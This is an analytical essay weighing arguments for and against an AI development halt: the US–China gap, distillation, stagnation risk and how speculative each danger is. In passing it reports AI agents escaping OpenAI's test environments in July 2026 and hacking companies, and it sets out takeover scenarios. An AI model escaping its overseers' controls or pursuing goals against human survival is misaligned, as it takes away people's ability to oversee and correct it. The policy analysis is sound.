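Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute compared China's best open-weight models with closed American ones and found a gap of four to seven months, down from between six and ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months.

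Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he suspects that Chinese companies are teaching to the test, perhaps without meaning to. Release dates can also understate the gap, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A late 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from a gap of six to seven months and adds about two more for this reason.

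ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. This figure relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relationship between compute and ability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is only about half that. The institute attributes the difference, which it estimates at about 6.5 months, to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one.

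A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation therefore equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The institute based its estimate for distillation on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's use of its R1 model to train smaller ones. ChinaTalk accepts that the evidence is scarce and other estimates vary widely, but suspects that 6.5 months is too low. Followers also hear about new methods, occasionally steal secrets, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months earlier. ChinaTalk calls all of this drafting, after the cycling practice of riding close behind the leader to save energy.

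### Why followers may slow down too

If Chinese companies get half their speed from American work, they should slow down when American companies do. Under one of two policies ChinaTalk considers, American companies would finish models as quickly as they do now but test them for six more months before release. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer for each new model to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even widen.

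The other policy would limit the compute that American companies use, or stop them from using AI to automate their research. If they gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eight-fold, and the lead it produces from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still gained Chinese companies 6.5 months, the Americans would stay about three months ahead. If they gave up three quarters, the lead from compute would be 6.5 months, and distillation could erase it. But distillation probably helps a follower less when the lead is smaller. If it always closed half the gap, American companies would still lead by about three months after giving up three quarters of their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would remove much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

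Recent events support the claim that Chinese developers depend on American ones. In November 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was late with its new flagship model, and one Reuters source partly blamed safeguards against distillation. Another said Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Both sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its latest model's performance. They also describe two kinds of dependence. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing distillation mainly delays updates to existing models, while losing rented chips delays the large training runs behind new ones. An American slowdown would reduce only what Chinese companies can copy, not the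 chips they can rent.

Some specialists think copying matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started. The big improvements then come from reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Chinese companies could also hire experts at home to write the data they now take from American models, though that would cost more.

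The safeguards against distillation complicate ChinaTalk's argument as well. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies will fall further behind, which gives the United States more room to slow down. But those companies will also depend less on American work, so an American slowdown will slow them less. The safeguards also hide a model's reasoning better than its actions. A developer who uses Claude to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese models are closest to American ones at writing software.

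ChinaTalk adds that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like, and that the size of the effect depends on when it begins.

### Slowing down and stopping

Unlike a slowdown, a national halt would stop the American frontier from advancing. If Chinese developers kept up their usual pace, they would match the best released American models in about seven months and the unreleased ones in about nine. They would be slower without new American work, but they could keep copying existing models until they caught up.

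Copying helps a follower catch up but doesn't take it past the frontier. To go further, it would need ideas of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute are unlikely to innovate faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Most compute goes on experiments. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the Americans.

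These are reasons to doubt that Chinese developers would overtake American ones who were still training models. They apply much less to an American halt, because a follower can pass a competitor who has stopped by continuing to improve. By the Institute for Progress's reasoning, Chinese companies working without help would reach any given level about 13 months after American ones. A three-month American halt would therefore leave American companies ahead, but a halt of several years would very probably let Chinese developers overtake them, unless those developers ran short of chips.

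Chinese developers might run short of computing power if the United States halted AI development. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. An American government could enforce such rules during a halt, so how quickly China overtook the United States would depend partly on American policy. The main alternative to American chips is Huawei's. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

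David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued against slowing down, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so every month counted. 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. If every month counts, a government that wants to protect its lead should worry at least as much about selling chips to its rival as about safety rules.

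Many of those rules would barely slow American companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds that companies could comply relatively cheaply with proposals that they publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help attack critical infrastructure. This is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation on these grounds, but it doesn't help supporters of a halt, which would stop training entirely.

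### Which country is more careful?

Chinese companies release most of their best models as open weights, so users can strip out the safeguards. Anthropic accuses its Chinese competitors of releasing near-frontier models without protections against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but nobody disputes that the weights are released. The third premise therefore has reasonable support on protection against misuse.

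The legal evidence is less clear. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public if it could influence opinion. Much of this process concerns political content. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, although a developer might well lose control of a model at that stage. In the United States, fear of cyberattacks using Claude Mythos led the White House to set up what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as a de facto preapproval system for frontier models. The article discusses whether Beijing will license its first comparable model, lock it down or let it spread, and Beijing's choice will be much better evidence than anything available now.

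American companies have a poor record of controlling their agents. In July 2026, for example, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Chinese laboratories have no comparable public record, but that may be because they disclose less, or because their agents are not yet capable enough to break out. A critic who says China would be less careful about losing control is therefore relying mainly on a general view of its government and companies.

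The critic's argument about timing is stronger. Chinese developers have tended to reach each dangerous capability about half a year after American ones, so they have had the chance to learn from American accidents. If they took the lead, they would lose that chance. On the other hand, a Chinese developer with no American competitor close behind might feel less pressure to rush.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

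The fourth premise covers two catastrophes, one of which is a developer losing control of a superintelligence. Human extinction would be equally bad whoever caused it, so for this catastrophe the critic has to show that a halt makes extinction more likely.

Suppose that an American attempt to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a less careful Chinese attempt has a 15% chance. If the United States halts and China continues, the risk is 15%. If both continue, the risk depends on what happens after the Americans succeed. If their superintelligence prevents a dangerous Chinese attempt or protects people from it, the risk is 10%, so halting would increase it. If it does neither, and the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%, so halting would reduce it. Critics of a halt who cite the Chinese danger therefore have to assume that an American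 success would largely remove that danger. That might be true, but it is a large assumption about a technology nobody has built.

The other catastrophe is that an authoritarian government might control superintelligence well enough to dominate other countries and entrench itself permanently. This would be an existential catastrophe even if humans never lost control of the AI. In an essay on where AI competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead with one in which the Chinese Communist Party competes close to the frontier, and urges policymakers to secure the first. Anthropic would benefit from many of the policies it recommends, including tighter controls on distillation.

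Asia Society doubts that a lead would be so decisive. It argues that AI development has no point at which one country becomes all-powerful, and that rivals eventually copy each advance. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. This comparison weakens both the fear of permanent Chinese domination and the hope that an American lead would keep the world safe. It may not apply if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since a lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

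The harder superintelligence is to control, the less it matters whether the American or Chinese government builds it, because neither would be in charge. A critic who mainly fears Chinese domination has to believe that developers can probably keep control, and should therefore worry less about American development too. Someone who thinks control is unlikely has more reason to want both countries to stop.

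### Halting together

The premises are most convincing for a long halt by one country. They are even easier to defend for a long halt by a single company, since its American competitors are closer behind than any Chinese developer. A halt that the United States and China both observed would be different, because it would cover the countries that produce the best models. Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown little interest in doing so, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

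The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about halting it. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI and China announced it simply as an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

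Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the summit the same day that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". The dispute over chips continued, and the two men expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

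Shared testing methods could make a later agreement easier, because governments must be able to recognise dangerous models before they can limit them. An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. But neither measure limits what anyone trains, so a joint halt was still far off at the end of 2026.

If the two countries did agree to halt, each might suspect the other of cheating. By the Institute for Progress's reasoning, a secret project with one sixteenth of the compute that American companies now have would run about 13 months behind where those companies would have been without a halt. It could therefore pass the point at which they stopped after a little over a year. To keep up that pace, however, its compute would have to grow as fast as theirs would have, and each new data centre would be harder to hide.

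A verified worldwide halt would aim to find such projects early. If inspectors succeeded, the first premise would be false and the other three would no longer matter. If they missed one, a country that had already broken its word might take the lead. Chips are easier to track than most weapons, since only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres use a lot of power. But inspectors would still need access to sites that governments prefer to keep secret, and powers that could be abused.

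## Technological stagnation as a catastrophic risk

A halt that every country obeyed would give no rival the lead, but critics argue that it could still be dangerous if technology got stuck near its present level. People can already build nuclear weapons and alter viruses, and have poor defences against both. A society that stays in this position runs some risk every year of destroying itself.

### Stuck at a dangerous level

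The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that technological stagnation could be catastrophic. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, he writes, people would have kept burning fossil fuels, with no good replacement, until the fuel ran out or the climate changed disastrously. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who has to keep climbing because she would eventually tire and fall if she stayed where she was. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* likewise argues that stagnation would leave humanity at a high level of risk until a nuclear war or environmental catastrophe ended it.

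Stagnation is dangerous because a state risk accumulates. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over a century and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a millennium. A hazard of 0.01% would reach the same totals in ten times as long. If the hazard instead started at 0.1% and shrank by 1% each year, the chance of catastrophe over all future time would be only about 10%. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard to keep falling.

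Risk can change even if technology doesn't. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, mainly because governments agreed to get rid of them. Risk could also rise during a technological plateau, as more countries and groups learned to use existing weapons. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns against assuming that society would stay the same if technology did, but adds that stasis is not always more dangerous than progress and that people have to compare the two in each case.

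In a 2013 paper, Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. This would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died of it, because of everything people would never achieve. The argument is strongest for someone who takes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist later, and it applies to a halt only if the halt becomes permanent.

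### Why growth may fade without AI

There is evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. In a 2020 paper, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

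Research effort grew quickly in the twentieth century because the population grew and a larger share of it went into research. That share can't rise forever, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* examines what would happen if the population then shrank.

In a simple version of his model, the growth rate of technology *A* is proportional to *N*/*A*ᵝ, where *N* is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the American economy. If *N* grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by about 0.33% a year. If *N* stays constant, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Starting from growth of 1% a year, technology takes about 230 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. If *N* shrinks by 1% a year, technology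 never gets more than about 59% above its starting level.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill argues that progress would be very slow if the world's only new technologies came from Switzerland. He thinks a shrinking population would eventually put the whole world in that position.

The philosopher Schliesser objects that growth models are unreliable over such long periods because small errors in them matter more as time passes. He also thinks MacAskill and Jones neglect the gains from raising education in much of the world to Swiss standards. Those gains could be large, but they would come only once. If better education quadrupled the world's research effort, that would sustain growth for about 26 years, since Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort must double about every 13 years to keep it going.

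Jones says his results are not a forecast, and that his model could fail in several ways, one being that AI might produce enough ideas to sustain growth while the population falls. An AI system that can do research can be copied, so the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of births. Critics of a halt fear that it would rule out this way of sustaining growth.

### The model of existential risk and growth

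In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the hazard added up over all future years, the chance of survival is e⁻ˣ.

At each level of technology, the cumulative hazard *X* grows by the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years humanity spends there. Ten years at a hazard of 0.2% a year add 0.02 to *X*, while five years add only 0.01. Faster progress brings dangerous technologies sooner, but humanity would have reached them anyway and spends less time at each level. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

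This argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed and faster growth makes no difference. The model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to make the world safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can make each year more dangerous but leave fewer dangerous years in total.

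In this model, the planner's spending can lower the hazard enough for survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter γ. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe eventually happens even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with standard estimates.

In their example, the hazard today is 0.1% a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change. Technology grows by 2% a year, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

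The model also implies that progress can be too slow. Suppose technology grows in proportion to *t*ᵏ, where *t* is time. With the numbers in the example, survival is possible only if *k* is above 5. In the simple version of Jones's model, a constant number of researchers gives a *k* of only about one third. The two models measure technology slightly differently, but this hardly matters with a gap so large. Together they suggest that a world with a stable population and no AI researchers would never become safe enough to survive indefinitely, although catastrophe might take many centuries.

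### When faster growth does not reduce risk

Safety may depend on how much time has passed as well as on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + *t*)⁻², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)¹·⁵, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Many supporters of an AI pause hold a similar view, since they think safety research and new institutions take years and AI is advancing too quickly for that work to keep up.

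Faster progress may also fail to help if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each experiment in a series could end in disaster, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, or increases it if hurried experiments are more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that stopping completely is the safest option in models where all the risk is of this kind. The first creation of superintelligence is a transition risk of this kind, so their model supports the case against a halt much less for AI than for nuclear weapons.

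Even where it applies, the optimistic result depends on good policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argues that governments buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology, according to a *Summary* of his paper. The 2024 version partly answers this objection by making the hazard depend on technology, but it still assumes that the planner can reduce the hazard by giving up consumption.

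The difficulty of finding new ideas is also a problem for both sides. It makes stagnation, and so a longer period of risk, more likely. But Aschenbrenner concedes in the original version that humanity may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe, even with continued growth, if the returns to research diminish rapidly and larger economies are much more dangerous.

Stagnation can also be safer for a very long time if the present hazard is low and the next stage is dangerous, as a commenter points out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction when people first build it and removes every other risk if it goes well. The cumulative risk of waiting would reach 20% after about 223 years at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, or after about 2,230 years at 0.01%. At the higher hazard, a halt of ten or twenty years would make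 up for the added background risk if it lowered the 20% by only one or two percentage points.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that pausing merely prolongs humanity's exposure to danger. But a passage it quotes from the paper says that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether. The same passage says that the safest growth rate is positive if there is any state risk at all. That is a reason not to stop all technological progress forever, but it leaves open whether to pause one dangerous kind.

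### Would a halt to frontier AI cause stagnation?

*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, applies the growth model to AI policy and concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but the model does not support this conclusion. Its main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology evenly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that nothing follows from it about speeding up or slowing down only some technologies. They think that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the overall speed of research. They also accept regulation of risky technologies, and well-targeted measures against risk that slow general progress only a little.

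A halt to frontier AI is much narrower than a halt to all technology, but how much it would slow general progress depends on how long it lasts. A halt of a few years would probably have a modest effect on growth, because scientists would still have today's general models and narrow systems such as AlphaFold 2, and the world's population is still growing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, even halting all technological progress for ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year would lower the chance of survival only from 65% to about 64.4%. If frontier AI supplied a fifth of the progress that lowers the hazard, halting AI alone would reduce the chance of survival by roughly a fifth as much.

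The critic has a better case over a century or more, because by then the population may be shrinking and better education would have made most of its one-time contribution. Stagnation might still end in other ways. Birth rates could recover, or people could use genetic technology to have children who are more likely to become great scientists, though that carries its own dangers. Narrow AI could also make each researcher more productive, but in Jones's model this has the same effect as adding researchers, so productivity would have to keep rising indefinitely to sustain growth. AI that can do research by itself is the only known way that such a large and lasting increase could plausibly happen. A permanent ban on it would therefore remove the most promising remedy for stagnation, though it would not cause stagnation by itself.

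AI systems already in use also create a state risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having existing models in the world. A pause temporarily removes the first danger, but the second continues, because a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are when the halt begins. If running them is already risky, supporters of a halt would have to restrict their use as well as the training of new ones. That would also take away some of the help scientists get from AI and slow research further.

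### Surveillance and a world authority

The institutions that enforce a halt might also cause stagnation. The investor Peter Thiel has made this argument in interviews and in a 2025 lecture series in San Francisco. He puts it in religious terms, suggesting that the Antichrist could take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and promising peace and safety. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the kind of person he meant.

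The argument holds without the theology. People who fear a catastrophe may agree to a world authority that can stop dangerous research everywhere. Such an authority would face no foreign rival, and it could ban any technology that threatened its power as too dangerous. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, calls a permanent global tyranny of this kind a "world in chains" and considers it an existential catastrophe.

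Continued AI development could make a permanent tyranny easier to run, even if a halt made one easier to set up. AI can already search video and messages for signs of dissent, and more capable AI would probably do it better and more cheaply. Thiel himself co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. When the journalist Ross Douthat interviewed him for the New York Times in 2025, Douthat suggested that a tyrant who wanted to stop progress would be glad to have Palantir's technology.

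Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes what such surveillance could look like. He argues that if someone discovered a way for individuals to destroy cities with cheap materials, civilisation could survive only with extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. In one scenario, everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity. Bostrom thinks this system could be abused, and he does not propose it as a way to enforce a halt.

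*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, argues that AI will become so cheap that maintaining a halt would require strict worldwide enforcement. Any country that broke the halt could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware 11 times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms could reduce the cost of AI even faster. The essay cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halves about every nine months.

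At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after two and a half years and 10²² after seven and a half. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave training runs below 10²² operations unregulated, so its limits would have to fall over time. Eventually inspectors would have to look for small groups of ordinary computers and for people developing or sharing better algorithms. The essay concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though its author is uncertain.

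A halt might slow these trends, because fewer companies would be making better chips and researchers could not test new algorithms on large models. In the early years, while frontier training still needed large data centres, inspectors would have to watch buildings far more than people. International inspectors already monitor uranium enrichment plants without a world government, and the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres while keeping separate armies, courts and police. An authority with access only to chips and data centres would have little power to stop research on vaccines or solar cells.

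A world tyranny is a remote danger if the halt lasts only a few years. It becomes more realistic over several decades if algorithms keep improving, because inspectors would need more power as training became cheaper. Some of the damage could also outlast the halt. The essay cites East Germany, where decades of communist rule affect how people vote long after reunification.

Its author says he would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for one were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. That description fits less well since OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The escape shows that loss of control can happen on a small scale, but not that a catastrophe is imminent.

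## Are the risks of a halt more speculative?

Supporters of a halt can concede that both sides can name a possible catastrophe, but argue that the evidence is too unequal for the two to cancel out. Grace (2026), who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, comes close to this view in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace thinks the harm from regulating AI too heavily is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too lightly. Others think the dangers of AI are the speculative ones. According to NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker asks why the debate centres on one future event instead of on evidence.

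Both complaints fit badly with the unquantifiability rule. The less people know about a danger, the harder it is to put a limit on its probability, so an activity is more likely to fail the rule if its danger is speculative than if it is well studied. Supporters of the rule can dismiss the dangers of a halt as speculative only if they set a minimum standard of evidence, and the dangers of frontier AI would then have to meet that standard too.

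### Arguments from mere possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) discusses how to reason about a technology when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. His subject is nanotechnology. Critics feared self-replicating machines, while enthusiasts expected cures for cancer. Both groups argued from mere possibility: *A* can lead to *B*, *B* would be terrible (or wonderful), so people should avoid (or pursue) *A*.

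Arguments from the mere possibility of harm are sometimes good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should put it down, even if he has no reason to believe it is loaded. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ, because they might prove toxic years later. That argument is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

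People can invent arguments of this kind without limit. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so might not acting, so Hansson would normally leave such possibilities out of a decision. He proposes two tests for finding the ones that matter:

- **Alternative effects:** Could *A* also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important?
- **Alternative causes:** Is *B*, or something as bad, just as plausible if people do not do *A*?

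The argument fails if the answer to either question is yes, or if nobody can tell which possibility is more plausible. Hansson adds that when the possibilities are equally important, this removes the reason against *A* but doesn't give a reason for it.

The claim that more capable AI could help someone start a pandemic does poorly on the test of alternative effects, because more capable AI could also help stop one. Nobody currently knows which effect is larger, so the possibility alone is not a good argument for or against a halt. The claim that AI could take over does well on the test of alternative causes if the halt is worldwide, since AI cannot take over if nobody builds it. This claim does worse if only the United States halts, because a Chinese developer might build the same system.

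Hansson also considers the hope that nanotechnology will provide cheap desalination. He thinks this hope is a reason to support research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular, unless someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it. Critics of a halt likewise have to outline what more capable AI would do against a danger that other tools could not. They can do this for a virus that nobody knows how to vaccinate against, but it is much harder for nuclear war.

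Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised. People have developed scenarios of AI takeover for decades and have spent far less effort on how a halt could go wrong, so the list of dangers from a halt may be short partly because few people have looked for them.

### When opposite possibilities cancel

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Denis Diderot answered that an imam could argue the same way. Later critics imagined a god who rewards atheists, which seems to cancel Pascal's reason for belief. The symmetry objection resembles this reply because it sets a catastrophe from halting against each catastrophe from development.

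Defenders of Pascal reply that an established religion has some evidence, such as testimony, while the god who rewards atheists is a philosophers' invention. This difference is of limited help to them, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Extinction is a finite loss on most views, so unequal evidence matters much more for AI. If development has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a halt has a 0.1% chance, the expected loss from extinction is a hundred times greater with development.

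In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves explained when possibilities cancel out. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when their children are conceived and so who is born. One of those children might become a dictator. But not helping might have the same result, and we have no reason to think it more likely if we help than if we don't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks people can treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

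People face complex cluelessness when they have specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-term effects and others to expect the opposite, but do not know how to weigh them. For instance, giving to a malaria charity saves children but may also change the size of the population for generations, which could be good or bad.

A halt to AI raises both kinds of cluelessness. It would change who meets whom and therefore who is born, but we can ignore that effect. Its effect on engineered pandemics involves complex cluelessness, because there are specific reasons to think AI would help attackers and specific reasons to think it would help defenders. These reasons do not simply cancel out. If they did, and development and a halt were therefore equally good, the prospect of slightly cheaper medicines would be enough to justify development, but few people who are unsure about extinction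 would let that decide the matter.

### Comparing the evidence

People call a danger speculative for several reasons, and a danger can be speculative in one way but not in another. Five questions cover most of them:

1. How many steps between the choice and the catastrophe has nobody demonstrated?
2. Do experts understand the mechanism?
3. Have smaller events of the same kind occurred?
4. Is there a historical frequency, or base rate?
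5. Do experts agree about the danger?

Anyone can make a story look less likely by dividing it into more steps, and several paths can lead to the same catastrophe. The table below therefore counts only broad steps that reasonable people doubt. Here, "AI misuse" means using AI to engineer a pandemic.

| Danger | Unproven steps | Mechanism | Precursors | Base rate | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
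| AI takeover | Three: AI becomes able to overpower humanity, pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, and nobody stops it | Partial: training can produce unintended goals, but the route to extinction is unclear | Partial: agents have escaped tests and hacked companies | None | Weak: opinions range from not credible to 70% |
| AI misuse | Two: AI gives an attacker decisive help, and the attack overwhelms all defences | Strong for disease, partial for AI's help | Partial: small biological attacks without AI | Partial: known for small attacks only | Moderate: many experts see a danger but disagree about its size |
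| Preventable pandemic | Two: more capable AI would stop it, and nothing else would | Strong for disease, partial for AI's help | Strong for pandemics, weak for AI stopping one | Strong for pandemics, none for ones only AI could stop | Strong that pandemics will recur, weak on AI's role |
| Rival's recklessness | Four or more: the rival overtakes, takes less care, builds decisive AI, and then loses control or dominates others | Partial | Partial: rivals have secretly continued banned weapons work | None for AI | Weak |
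| Permanent stagnation | Three: the halt never ends, nothing else restores growth, and people cannot make existing technology safe | Partial: it depends on growth models | Partial: new ideas are getting harder to find | None | Weak |

Misuse is the danger of AI development with the best evidence. In 2001, someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, which shows that some people will use biological weapons. Nobody has shown that AI would turn such a person into a mass killer. But the worry about misuse does not depend on superintelligence, and people who doubt that AI will cause extinction often share a version of it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, for example, expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in computer security, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

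The evidence that a rival would lose control of AI cannot be better than the evidence for AI takeover, because the rival scenario requires all the same steps and a few more. The fear of domination by a rival also depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." That could be true only if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage a country has. A critic who thinks such AI is too speculative to justify a halt cannot also use it to show that a halt is dangerous.

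The rival's behaviour has a precedent. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, secretly expanded its own programme, and in 1979 accidentally released anthrax in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. This makes it plausible that a state would cheat on a halt and be careless as well. The precedent is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, since the accident was not a global catastrophe and continuing the American programme would probably not have prevented it.

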